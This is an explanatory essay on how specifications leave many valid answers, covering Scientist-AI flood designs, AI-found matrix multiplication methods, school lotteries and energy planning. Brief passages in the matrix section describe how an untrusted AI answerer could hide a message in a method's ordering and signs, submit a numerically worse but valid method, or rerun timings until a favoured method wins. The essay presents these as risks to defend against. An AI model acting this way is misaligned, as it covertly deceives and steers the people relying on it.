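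The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. A town that gets no design still faces floods from its river, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Answers that each pass the threshold could also add up to a large harm, for example, if a thousand cities all relied on one supplier. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk, which people must also choose.

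Some critics doubt that the predictor would stay free of goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, supports the short-term plan to train existing language models to suggest what might go wrong with a request, but calls the Scientist AI plan as a whole "not doable". It argues that enough intelligence can bring with it goals and the means to act. A comment on the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that any mismatch between its world model and reality could have the same effect as a lasting goal, even if the system had no hidden aims and its predictions were accurate.

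The comment does not give an example, but something similar could happen in design work even if the AI had no room to choose its answer, because the one correct probability can still be systematically wrong. If most of the data came from steel bridges, that probability might be too pessimistic about timber for years, and town after town would build in steel although nobody had chosen that outcome.

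Bengio and colleagues argue for the scaffold because its goals are explicit, whereas an ordinary AI agent's goals may be hidden in its learned weights. This is an advantage for the flood scheme, because a and b are two numbers in a file, and a villager who finds b set at 20 knows what to object to. The town could also publish the scores of all the candidates, much as some energy planners show people several plans.

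The source of the candidates is harder to inspect. If the scaffold asks an untrusted AI for ideas, an auditor can read the line of code that makes the request but can't see why the AI proposed a wall, a basin and pumps. The town can partly make up for this by accepting candidates from anyone. A resident who thinks of the marsh can submit it, and the predictor will answer the same questions about it as about the wall.

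## Matrix multiplication: many checkable designs found by AI

AI systems have proposed thousands of valid methods for multiplying two *matrices*, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and a short program can check any of them. Scientific software and neural networks multiply matrices constantly, so even a slightly faster method is useful.

### A method as a list of products

Take two matrices A and B with two rows and two columns each, and write a12 for the entry of A in row 1 and column 2. Their product C has four entries, and each is the sum of two multiplications. For example,

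c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22

That makes eight multiplications and four additions in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven multiplications, which Perminov sets out in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026):

| Seven products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a21 + a22) b11 | c12 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a11 (b12 − b22) | c21 = m2 + m4 |
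| m4 = a22 (b21 − b11) | c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a11 + a12) b22 | |
| m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | |
| m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | |

Expanding m3 + m5 gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct c12. To check a whole method, a program expands every entry of C and confirms that, after cancellation, each product of an entry of A and an entry of B appears once where the definition includes it and nowhere else. This takes 64 conditions for 2 by 2 matrices and 4,096 for 4 by 4. A method that meets them all is correct for every pair of matrices, so a hostile answerer cannot get a wrong one accepted.

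Strassen's method needs 18 additions instead of four, but it still saves work on large matrices. The method never swaps the order of two factors, so it also works when the entries are themselves large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them, so saving a multiplication outweighs the extra additions. If the same method is also used to multiply the blocks, the number of multiplications for matrices with n rows grows like n^2.81 instead of n^3.

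### Thousands of methods with the same count

Applying Strassen's method twice, once to blocks and once inside them, multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For half a century, nobody knew of a different kind of method that also used 49.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searched for methods by playing a game. The board holds what still has to be computed. Each move adds one product to a list of products and subtracts its contribution from the board, and the game ends when nothing is left. AlphaTensor lost a point per move, so the shortest list got the best score.

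In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic its best methods used 49, and it found more than 50,000 of them. Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of these are *non-equivalent*, meaning that no symmetry of the problem turns one into another. None of the 14,235 is equivalent to Strassen's method.

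DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs that find such methods. It tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). One of the improved methods multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices using 48 multiplications, but its coefficients are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon presented a method that avoids complex numbers and works in any number system that allows halving.

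Even more methods are known for 3 by 3 matrices. The best of these use 23 multiplications, and Perminov counts at least 78,634 non-equivalent ones. He found many of them by repeatedly changing one valid method into another. For example, suppose a method adds a·b to one entry of the answer and a·c to another. It can instead add a·(b + c) to the first entry, then subtract a·c from the first and add it to the second. The result and the number of multiplications stay the same, but after many such changes, there may be no symmetry that connects the new method to the original.

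For methods with whole-number coefficients, 23 multiplications is the proven minimum, and Perminov's own collection contains 43,715 non-equivalent methods of this kind. Requiring the fewest multiplications therefore leaves tens of thousands of methods tied instead of selecting one.

### Copies of the same method

Many valid answers are the same method written differently. The seven products in Strassen's method can come in any order. Each product can also have the signs of both its factors changed, or the sign of just one if the method then subtracts the product where it used to add it, and vice versa. These choices give about 83 million ways to write the same method. For a method with 49 products, the order and signs could carry about 300 bits, enough for an untrusted answerer to hide a message of about 38 characters.

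Fixing the order and signs would close this channel, as with a canonical form for code, and here the algorithm would be no worse in exact arithmetic. The asker doesn't have to demand this, because a program can sort the list when it arrives. Fawzi and colleagues fixed the signs similarly when training AlphaTensor, so its neural network wouldn't waste capacity on equivalent moves.

Another symmetry, which changes more than the notation, is to mix the rows of A reversibly, multiply, and then undo the mixing in the answer. Building these steps into the coefficients gives a new list with the same number of products. *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2022) gives an algorithm that picks one representative from each family of such copies, for finite number systems such as arithmetic modulo 2. The aim was to check quickly whether a newly found method is really new, and any representative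 works equally well for that. But the choice of copy may matter a great deal to someone who wants to run the method.

The 2 by 2 case shows this most clearly, because every method with seven multiplications is a symmetric copy of Strassen's. One copy, Winograd's variant, needs 15 additions instead of 18 but is less accurate.

Accuracy is an issue because computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three, and a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 1,000,000. The correct c12 is 1, and the ordinary method gets it right. In Strassen's method, m3 is 1 − 1,000,000 = −999,999, which the computer rounds to −1,000,000. Adding m5, which is 1,000,000, gives 0. The algebraic check could not catch this error, because it assumes exact arithmetic.

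*Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* (2022) compares the methods by their *growth factor*, a number that governs how large the rounding errors can become:

| Method for 2 by 2 matrices | Multiplications | Additions | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Strassen's | 7 | 18 | 14.83 |
| Winograd's variant | 7 | 15 | 17.85 |

The three ranked in the same order of accuracy in the same paper's experiments. So a rule that minimized multiplications and broke ties by minimizing additions would choose Winograd's variant, the least accurate of the three.

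The family also contains more accurate copies than either. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2024), in *Strassen's algorithm is not optimally accurate*, searched it for copies with a small growth factor and found one within 2.6% of the best possible value. The more accurate copies needed slightly more operations. The researchers offset this with a *change of basis*, which converts the matrices into another form before the main calculation and converts the answer back afterwards. They report better accuracy in practice than earlier fast 2 by 2 methods, with a number of operations that for large matrices is as low as the best known.

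The choice of copy matters for larger matrices too. The published 48-multiplication method without complex numbers needed 315 other operations (additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants). In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) found a symmetric copy that needs 204.

This makes it risky to choose a representative by an arbitrary rule. But known transformations turn any copy into any other, so an asker who receives a poor copy can search for a better one, as the 2026 team did. These transformations don't connect non-equivalent methods, so the asker would need a wider search, such as Perminov's, to find those.

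### Rules that might select one method

The fewest multiplications may not even mean the least arithmetic. If one applies a method to blocks, then to blocks within blocks, and so on down to single numbers, the total number of operations for large n is roughly

7.375 × n^2.7925 for the 204-operation method with 48 multiplications

5.727 × n^2.8074 for the best known version of Strassen's method applied twice, with 49

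These figures come from Dumas and colleagues, and neither version uses a change of basis. The method with 48 multiplications has the smaller exponent, so it eventually needs fewer operations, but only when the matrix has more than about 24 million rows. A matrix that size would fill more than 2,000 terabytes even at four bytes per number. With the original 315 operations, it would take about 4 × 10^18 rows. In practice people stop subdividing well before they reach single numbers, which favours the method with fewer multiplications. Operation counts also don't measure running time. Still, someone who demanded the fewest multiplications for a matrix of ordinary size could get a method that uses more operations in total.

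The minimum number of multiplications also depends on which numbers are permitted. For 4 by 4 matrices, the lowest known count is 47 in arithmetic modulo 2 and 48 in arithmetic that allows halving. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication methods to ordinary arithmetic by giving each coefficient a plus or minus sign, but a logic program proved that no choice of signs would work.

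Counting additions to break ties between methods is hard because a method can reuse intermediate sums. If two products both need a11 + a12, that sum only has to be computed once. The first 3 by 3 method with 23 multiplications, from 1976, used 98 additions as originally written, but researchers later found a way to evaluate it with 62. Other methods, not equivalent to that one, have since reduced the number to 55. A rule that made the 1976 method canonical would have excluded these later methods.

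*A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026) shows how much a method's addition count depends on the procedure used to find it. Three methods from December 2025 were tied at 58 additions until the paper recounted them with a better procedure, which gave 56 for two of them and 55 for the third. Finding the shortest way to evaluate a method is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a count is minimal. The specification writer must also decide whether to allow a change of basis, which lowers the record to 51 additions.

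These 3 by 3 records have limited practical use. Perminov points out that a 3 by 3 method would need at most 21 multiplications to beat Strassen's on large matrices, so the methods with 23 cannot. Choosing the wrong one of the 78,634 would mean doing more additions, but it has not kept anyone from having a faster program.

Perminov's collection includes one method for each *rank pattern*, a kind of fingerprint that symmetric copies share. If several methods have the same pattern, he first prefers those with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, which work in any number system and need no multiplication by constants. He then prefers the method with the fewest non-zero coefficients, a rough guide to the number of additions. In June 2026 Perminov found a method with 138 non-zero coefficients, fewer than in any published method. His selection rule excluded it because its coefficients include halves, while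 another method with the same pattern uses only −1, 0 and 1, although it has 146 non-zero coefficients. He printed the 138-coefficient method in an appendix instead.

An error bound would be a sensible addition to the specification. One of the main numbers in the standard bound, where lower is better, ranges from 136 to 1,046 among AlphaTensor's methods with 49 multiplications, compared with 144 for Strassen's method applied twice. All these methods pass the algebraic check, so a hostile answerer who wanted less reliable results could submit one near 1,046. A program can prevent this by calculating the number from the list of products and rejecting anything above 144, although the bound is a guaranteed limit and actual errors may be much smaller. More than one method would still qualify. To require the most accurate method, the rule's writer would have to choose a measure of error. In the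 2 by 2 case, the measure that gives the tightest guarantees was not the one that best matched the accuracy Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic observed in their experiments.

### Naming the machine

If the asker mainly wants speed, the specification could require the fastest method on a particular machine. Fawzi and colleagues tested something close to this by giving AlphaTensor an extra reward for methods that ran quickly on a chosen processor, either an Nvidia V100 graphics chip or Google's TPU v2 machine-learning chip. They divided each matrix into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, applied the new method once, and used existing software to multiply the blocks.

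The table gives the speed-up over the standard method on the TPU, for two methods that AlphaTensor tuned to different matrix sizes.

| Rows in each matrix | Strassen's method applied twice | Tuned for 8,192 rows | Tuned for 16,384 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | **10.3%** | 9.0% |
| 10,240 | 9.0% | **12.4%** | 11.9% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | **13.9%** | 13.0% |
| 14,336 | 9.2% | **13.4%** | 13.0% |
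| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | **13.5%** |
| 18,432 | 6.9% | 12.3% | **14.3%** |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | **15.8%** |

The trade publication ActuIA reported a gain of 10–20% for the two processors together. The results are from 2022, on processors that were not new even then, so they are weak evidence of the gains available today.

Tuning produced methods with more additions than Strassen's. They were faster anyway because the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, could merge many of their operations into single steps. So the tie-break by additions can select a slower method, as well as a less accurate one. Between Strassen's method applied twice and a tuned method with more additions, it would select Strassen's, losing 3.7 percentage points of speed-up at 8,192 rows on the TPU. Fawzi and colleagues did not time the thousands of other methods, or the version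 of Strassen's with the fewest additions, so their results don't show how much speed the rule would lose across the whole set.

In tests, each tuned method ran slower on the other processor than the method tuned for that processor. A single canonical method for all machines would therefore be slower than necessary on at least one of these two.

Adding the machine to the specification helps but isn't enough. In the table, the method tuned for 8,192 rows is best on the same TPU up to 14,336 rows, and the one tuned for 16,384 is best from there on. If a specification writer tests at 8,192 rows and the asker later works with 16,384, the rule selects the method with an 11.2% speed-up when one with 13.5% was available. An asker who cares only about speed loses at least 2.3 percentage points of speed-up, and more if a still faster method remains undiscovered.

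The writer also has to know how precise the numbers need to be, since Fawzi and colleagues used a 32-bit format on the graphics chip and a 16-bit one on the TPU. The compiler matters too, because the gains depended on which operations it merged. The writer must also decide what to time. Fawzi and colleagues left out the time spent moving matrices to and from the graphics chip's memory, reasoning that most users do many multiplications in a row. Someone who needs only one multiplication might want to include that time.

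The timing also needs rules. When Fawzi and colleagues first timed one of AlphaTensor's methods repeatedly on graphics chips, its advantage over Strassen's method applied twice varied from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the chips kept changing their clock speed. That range is much wider than the gap between the two tuned methods at any size in the table. A contest based on single timings could easily have produced the wrong winner, and an untrusted answerer running the contest could have repeated it until a favoured method won. The researchers greatly reduced the variation by timing each method alternately with Strassen's and taking the median ratio. They also fixed the clock speed for their final figures on the graphics chip.

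With all this settled, a program can time any submitted method, but it can't confirm that no faster one exists. In practice, "the fastest method" means the fastest on a list, and whoever makes the list can leave methods out, as with the flood schemes. For matrix multiplication, the person asking can at least start from public collections, check every entry by algebra and time the ones that suit the job. When the machine or its compiler changes, the winning method will still be correct, but someone will have to repeat the timings to learn whether it is still the fastest.

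## School places: the measured cost of arbitrary tie-breaks

Cities that let families choose among public schools often have thousands of equally valid ways to assign places, and many use a lottery to pick one. Because the cities keep the families' lists of preferred schools, researchers can rerun the lottery hundreds of times and count the pupils who could have had a school they preferred without leaving anyone else worse off.

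### How a lottery number settles a place

Each family ranks schools, and each school ranks pupils by published priorities, such as having a sibling there or living nearby. Many cities then run *deferred acceptance*, an algorithm from a 1962 paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley:

1. Every pupil applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of seats it has, and turns the rest away.
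3. Every pupil without a school applies to the next one on their list.
4. Each school compares the newcomers with the pupils it was keeping, keeps the highest-ranked of them all, and turns the rest away.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nobody has an application left to make. The provisional places then become final.

The result is *stable*, meaning that any school a pupil prefers to their own is full of pupils with equal or higher priority there. Stability is the main condition in the specification, so every stable assignment is a valid answer. If no school ranks two pupils equally, deferred acceptance finds the stable assignment that every pupil likes at least as much as any other stable one.

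In practice, schools rank many pupils equally. Ghent, in Belgium, sorts about 5,000 applicants a year into four priority classes. A school with one seat left and fifty applicants in the same class can't carry out step 2, so the city gives the pupils random numbers, and the pupil with the lowest number gets the seat.

A small example shows what this can cost. Each school has one seat.

| Pupil | List | School | Priorities |
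|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | X | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Z, Y, X | Y | 2 first, then 1 and 3 equally |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Z | 3, 1, 2 |

Suppose the lottery favours pupil 1 at Y. In the first round, pupils 1 and 3 apply to Y, which keeps pupil 1, and pupil 2 applies to Z. Pupil 3 then tries Z, which prefers pupil 3 and turns pupil 2 away. Pupil 2 tries Y, which prefers pupil 2 and turns pupil 1 away. Pupil 1 ends up at X, pupil 2 at Y and pupil 3 at Z, so everyone has their second choice.

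If the lottery favours pupil 3 instead, Y rejects pupil 1 at once, pupil 1 goes to X as before, and the process stops with pupils 2 and 3 both at their first choice. Winning the lottery did not help pupil 1, who held Y only long enough to start a chain of rejections that led Y to reject pupil 1 too.

### Repairing the result

Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, gave a fast algorithm for removing such losses after the lottery. It starts from any stable assignment and goes back to the original priorities, with their ties:

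1. For each school, find the pupils who would prefer it to the school they have, and shortlist those with the highest priority. Pupils who tie for highest all go on the shortlist.
2. Look for a ring of pupils in which each is on the shortlist for the next one's school.
3. Move each pupil in the ring to the next one's school, and start again. Stop when there is no ring left.

In the example, pupils 1 and 3 both prefer Y to what they have and tie there, so both are on its shortlist. Pupil 2 is on the shortlist for Z. Pupils 2 and 3 therefore form a ring and swap places. Erdil and Ergin proved that whenever another stable assignment would be better for some pupils and worse for none, such a ring exists, so the algorithm never stops too early.

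Their published program had a bug that sometimes made it produce unstable assignments, as Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2026) report in *Smart Lotteries in School Choice*.

The city may also have to choose between repairs, because different rings may help different pupils. No stable assignment improves on the algorithm's result without hurting someone, but another repair might have raised the average by more. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding the repair with the best average is NP-hard. *The Trade-off Between Minimal Instability and Larger Improvements over Deferred Acceptance* (2025) considers improvements that need not be stable, and shows that such improvements can exist even when no single pupil gains under all of them. In its example with four pupils, two well-known methods would let just two of them trade places.

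### New York's 78,728 applicants

The best-known measurements come from economists who helped New York City redesign its high school admissions in 2003–04. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, took the lists that eighth-graders submitted in the main round for 2006–07, which could name up to 12 choices. They drew 250 random lotteries, ran deferred acceptance with each, and then applied Erdil and Ergin's repair. They also ran it with a separate lottery for every school. These are the average numbers of pupils:

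| Result | One lottery for all schools | A separate lottery per school | One lottery, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 32,105 | 29,850 | 32,702 |
| Second or third choice | 23,575 | 24,422 | 23,591 |
| Fourth to twelfth choice | 17,434 | 19,030 | 16,822 |
| No place in this round | 5,613 | 5,427 | 5,613 |

With one lottery, about 1,500 pupils, or 1.9%, could have had a school they preferred without anyone losing out. They would have moved up their lists by about 2.4 places on average, which is about a twentieth of a place per pupil when spread over all applicants. The loss was small, but the repair could improve the assignment from every one of the 250 lotteries.

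If the city judges an assignment by the average rank of pupils' assigned schools on their lists, this gives a minimum for the usefulness cost. The repaired assignment is valid and better than the one the lottery selected, but it may not be the best.

Boston's loss was far smaller. Among roughly 2,900 applicants to elementary school, the repair helped six or seven on average, and in 6% of the lotteries there was nothing to repair. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues think this is mainly because families in Boston want different things, partly because of the city's geography and transport and partly because the children are younger. Both cities used the same tie-break, so knowing that a tie-break is arbitrary is little help in predicting how large the loss will be.

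New York could have helped about 4,300 more pupils, another 5.5%, if it had also given up stability. But almost 35,000 pupils would then have been passed over by a school they preferred in favour of someone it ranked lower. Most of these cases involved programmes that rank applicants themselves, and such a programme might have arranged privately to admit the pupils it wanted. Schools had done something similar under the old system. According to a city official, a school with room for 100 new pupils might have declared 40 seats and filled the other 60 privately.

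### What the loss buys

New York did not adopt the repair. The program that assigns places is public and nobody suspects it of pursuing its own aims, but families might misstate their preferences to get a better school. Deferred acceptance gives them no reason to, as long as they can list as many schools as they like. A pupil rejected by a popular school competes for the next one on the same terms as if they had listed it first.

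A repair removes that protection. Suppose the city uses one, the lottery again favours pupil 1 at Y, and pupil 3's real order is Y, X, Z. If pupil 3 is honest, Y turns pupil 3 away and pupil 3 gets the free seat at X. Pupils 1 and 2 have their first choices, so there is nothing to repair. But if pupil 3 falsely ranks Z above X, the lists are the same as in the original example. Deferred acceptance puts pupil 3 at Z, and the repair then moves pupil 3 to Y. The false ranking has given pupil 3 a first choice and moved pupil 1 from Y to X.

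Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved that, whatever the tie-break, any mechanism that does at least as well as deferred acceptance for every pupil in every case, and better for some pupil in some case, will sometimes reward a false list. To see why, suppose such a mechanism never rewards a false list. In some case, it gives a pupil school S where deferred acceptance would have given that pupil something worse.

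- Now imagine that this pupil would really accept only S. Deferred acceptance would leave the pupil with no place. Otherwise, listing only S would have been a profitable lie in the original case, and deferred acceptance never rewards lies.
- The new mechanism must place exactly the same pupils as deferred acceptance. It can't drop anyone, and it could place someone extra only in an empty seat, which deferred acceptance would already have given to a pupil who wanted it.
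- So a pupil who honestly lists only S gets nothing from the new mechanism, but the same pupil could submit the original longer list and get S.

It is much less clear how often families would exploit this. Pupil 3 had to guess the other lists. If pupil 2 had listed Z, X, Y, the same lie would have left pupil 3 at Z, pupil 3's last choice, with no ring to repair it. Erdil and Ergin argued that the gains from misreporting are limited for this kind of reason. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues were more worried, because parents can easily see which schools are popular and might list them in the hope of trading them later. Nobody knew what lists families would submit to a mechanism with a repair, so the figure of 1,500 is what New York could have gained if every family had kept listing the same schools.

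Honest lists are also useful beyond the assignment. Officials can simply advise families to list the schools they want, which matters most to families with little time to study the system. The city also learns from the lists which schools people want, and New York has closed some that turned out to be unpopular.

*Allocating Students to Schools*, a survey of the field by Che, Grenet and He (2025), still calls the gain from repair "rather modest" compared with what the city would give up. Aziz and colleagues suggest that New York also turned the repair down because it overrides lottery numbers and could invite legal trouble. In the three-pupil example, pupil 3 would get the seat at Y even though pupil 1 had a better lottery number there. The city could truthfully tell pupil 1's parents that their child could not have had Y anyway, but that might not persuade them.

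### One lottery or many

New York's officials at first wanted a separate lottery for every school. They thought this was fairer because, with a single lottery, a pupil who drew the worst number would lose every tie. The economists argued for a single lottery, but the officials were not convinced until simulations with that year's actual lists showed that it gave more pupils one of their top choices.

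The 2006–07 figures show the same pattern. A single lottery for all schools gave about 2,250 more pupils their first choice than separate lotteries at each school, but left about 190 more without a place. With separate lotteries, a pupil who loses at their first choice gets a new number at their second, and may push out someone who had listed that school first. A single lottery makes this less likely because the pupil keeps the same bad number.

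Separate lotteries can also leave two pupils each holding the place the other wants. Suppose Anna and Ben prefer North school to South, Cara and Dirk prefer South to North, and each school has one seat and no priorities. North's lottery puts them in the order Dirk, Anna, Ben, Cara, and South's in the order Ben, Cara, Dirk, Anna. All four apply to their first choice, and North keeps Anna while South keeps Cara. Ben then applies to South and takes Cara's seat, while Dirk applies to North and takes Anna's. Neither Anna nor Cara can get into the other school. Dirk finishes at North and Ben at South, although each prefers the other's school.

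Amsterdam ran into this problem in 2015, when it introduced deferred acceptance with a separate lottery per school. Parents who found that their children could gain by swapping places went to court for permission and lost. According to the economist Hessel Oosterbeek's summary in the blog post *The Amsterdam court rules on school choice* (2015), the judge reasoned that trading would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, and that allowing it that year would make the system unusable in future.

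Both reasons make sense in the example. If Ben and Dirk swapped, Ben would get North although Anna was ahead of him in North's lottery, and Dirk would get South although Cara was ahead of him there. If pupils could trade afterwards, they could benefit from applying to a school just to have a place to trade. Refusing the swap protected the rule but left both pupils at the wrong schools.

The following year the city changed the rule instead, giving each pupil one lottery number that was valid at every school (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2016, *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016*). When schools have no priorities, deferred acceptance with one lottery gives the same result as letting pupils choose in the order of their numbers. No two pupils can then both want to swap, because whichever of them chose first could have taken the other's place.

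This doesn't settle which lottery is fairer. Van der Klaauw, in *Schoolkeuze*, a Dutch lecture on the Amsterdam system, lists several aims a city might have, including giving as many pupils as possible their first choice and placing as few as possible outside their top five. A single lottery is better for the first aim, and separate lotteries can be better for the second. The seats and the pupils' lists are the same either way, so whoever chooses the number of lotteries is choosing which aim to put first. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) models an intermediate option, partly correlated lotteries, in which a bad number at one school makes a bad number at another more likely but not certain.

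A city must also decide what to tell families about the draw. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) describes applicants who know their lottery number while they are still applying, and an official tool that uses the number to predict their chance of an offer. If applicants can list only a few schools, a pupil with a bad number may do better to leave out popular schools and list ones that are more likely to make an offer. When pupils do this, the lists no longer show which schools they most want.

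Families must also trust that the authority followed its own rule. A pupil sees only part of the result, so they may be unable to tell whether a surprising rejection broke the rule. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) studies when pupils could detect a departure from the announced rule. It finds that if schools have no priorities and use one lottery, deferred acceptance and two of its main alternatives all give the same result, so they are equally credible. This equivalence no longer holds if schools use separate lotteries.

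### Improving the odds before the draw

Erdil and Ergin's method starts from the lottery's result and improves it. Aziz and colleagues instead change the odds before the lottery, which can help even when no single result can be improved.

In their example, pupils 1 and 2 both want school A most, and pupils 3 and 4 both want B. The second choice of pupils 1 and 3 is C, and that of pupils 2 and 4 is D. Each school has one seat and gives equal priority to all pupils who rank it first or second. An ordinary lottery gives every pupil a half chance of their first choice, three-eighths of their second and one-eighth of their third. Some pupils get their third choice because the losers at A and B sometimes have the same second choice.

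A coin toss can prevent that. On heads, pupils 1 and 4 get their first choices, pupil 2 goes to D, and pupil 3 goes to C. On tails, pupils 2 and 3 get their first choices, pupil 1 goes to C, and pupil 4 goes to D. Everyone still has a half chance of their first choice, but nobody gets their third. Both assignments were also possible under the ordinary lottery, so the improvement comes from excluding the others.

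Aziz and colleagues tested the idea on 152 families' applications to kindergartens in Harku, Estonia, using four sets of priorities they constructed themselves. With the set that had the most ties, repair after the draw improved the odds for 11% of the children, while their method improved them for 74%. Among the children who benefited, the average gain was almost twelve times as large with their method, but still only about a twentieth of a place.

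They also used four years of data from Ghent. In 2023, their method improved the odds for 23% of pupils, with an average gain among those pupils of 0.12 of a rank. Repair after the draw improved the odds for 16%, with an average gain of 0.02. Most of the larger gain comes from fewer than two extra pupils, on average, getting any place at all, and pupils who had a place either way gained very little. The researchers counted having no place as worse than the last of the 75 schools, so each extra pupil placed raises the average a lot. This may be the right way to count for a family that would otherwise have had no school.

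Ghent already uses efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which lets pupils waive a priority when doing so doesn't affect their own place, and which can produce unstable assignments. Ghent has therefore accepted a method that, by the 2009 theorem, must sometimes reward a false list. Aziz and colleagues' method has the same weakness. They prove that no mechanism can at once be safe from false lists, always produce stable assignments, and leave no stable way to improve pupils' odds.

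### How much a lost place matters

All these figures count places on a list, but a drop from first to second choice can matter much more to some families than to others. Che and colleagues illustrate this with three pupils who all rank schools A, B and C in that order. The first two pupils value A at 4 and B at 1, the third values A at 3 and B at 2, and all three value C at 0. A fair lottery is worth 5/3 to each pupil. If the third pupil instead takes B for certain and the other two toss a coin for A and C, each pupil's expected value rises to 2. Deferred acceptance can't produce this arrangement when pupils rank honestly, because their three lists are identical.

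Under an older method called immediate acceptance, places become final in each round, so a pupil who tries for A first and is turned down may find B already full. The third pupil therefore has a reason to list B first, and the city can learn something from this strategic list that an honest ranking leaves out. At a public hearing in Boston in 2005, a parent objected that ending such strategies would take away what little power parents had.

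The theoretical result behind this example assumes that all pupils rank schools the same way, that schools have no priorities, and that families strategise well. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2015) compared the methods using applications made in Amsterdam under immediate acceptance and a survey of pupils' true preferences. About 8% of pupils had applied to a school other than their favourite. Deferred acceptance with one lottery would have given higher average welfare than immediate acceptance.

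There is also some doubt about whether losing a lottery harms a pupil's education. Ketel, Oosterbeek and colleagues compared Amsterdam pupils who won and lost the lottery for their first-choice school. The losers went to schools with different teachers and classmates, and at a different distance from home, but the researchers found no negative effect on their academic results or on anything else they measured, including time spent on homework and satisfaction with the school. This is reassuring about Amsterdam, where the alternatives may all be decent, but it doesn't show how much losing a lottery would harm pupils in a city with a few very bad schools.

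## Energy plans: one cheapest plan among many nearly as cheap

Energy planners commonly choose the cheapest plan that would meet demand. Cost bears on a plan's quality, whereas a lottery number is unrelated to how much a pupil would gain from a school. Everyone who pays an energy bill has some interest in low costs, so one might expect this rule to sacrifice much less than an arbitrary tie-break.

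Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity. Wind power costs 50 a unit and solar 51, and either could supply all of it. The cheapest plan is all wind, at 5,000. All solar costs 5,100, only 2% more, and any mix of the two costs something in between. If solar turns out to cost 49 instead of 51, the cheapest plan is all solar.

The error is small in money terms. A region that built all wind and then found that solar cost 49 would have paid 5,000 instead of 4,900. But the two plans use different land and buy from different suppliers. Suppose the only windy site is a ridge, and the residents would pay 300 to keep it clear of turbines. Even at 51 a unit, all solar would cost only 100 more than all wind, so it would be better by 200. That 200 is the usefulness cost of demanding the cheapest plan.

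The rule also leaves a great deal of influence to an untrusted answerer that supplies the prices. Raising the estimated price of wind by just over 2% reverses the whole plan, and nobody can forecast prices that accurately decades ahead.

Such jumps are typical of *linear programs*, models in which every cost and limit is proportional to the amounts involved. The cheapest plan is found at a corner of the permitted range, here all wind or all solar. Realistic models include more limits, such as nights without sun, so they usually give mixtures, but a small price change can still move the answer to a distant corner.

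### Breeder reactors and a 2% advantage

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, spent more than seven years and about $6.5 million on a study of the world's energy supply, published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. Its projections for the next 50 years gave a large share to fast breeder reactors, which can produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, traced this share to a 2% cost advantage for breeders in the input data, starting 25 years into the projections. One of the study's widely publicised conclusions implied building a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

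Keepin found that the study's final projections nearly duplicated the assumptions fed into its models, although the study had called its conclusions robust. Whoever wrote those assumptions had therefore largely chosen the plan. Keepin criticised only the projections and thought the rest of the programme had contributed a great deal. He was able to make this criticism partly because the institute had by then released a 570-page account of its models and data, which an earlier critic had not had. Even so, he traced the reactors' role in one case to input data that the institute had not documented.

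### Searching for plans that differ

In the 1979 article *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill had already objected to models built to find "the answer". Such models leave out important parts of a planning problem, so the best plan may be one they rank as inferior. Adding a second objective doesn't necessarily help. If an all-wind plan beats an all-solar plan on both cost and emissions, a model with those two objectives will reject the all-solar plan, even though the residents near the ridge prefer it. Brill wanted planners to use optimisation to generate alternatives that people could then evaluate and develop.

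Planners now call this *modelling to generate alternatives*. It works as follows:

1. Find the lowest possible cost, C.
2. Require every further plan to cost at most (1 + ε) × C, where ε is an allowance such as 2%.
3. Replace cost as the objective with something that leads to a different plan, such as using as little wind as possible, and solve the model again.
4. Repeat with other objectives.

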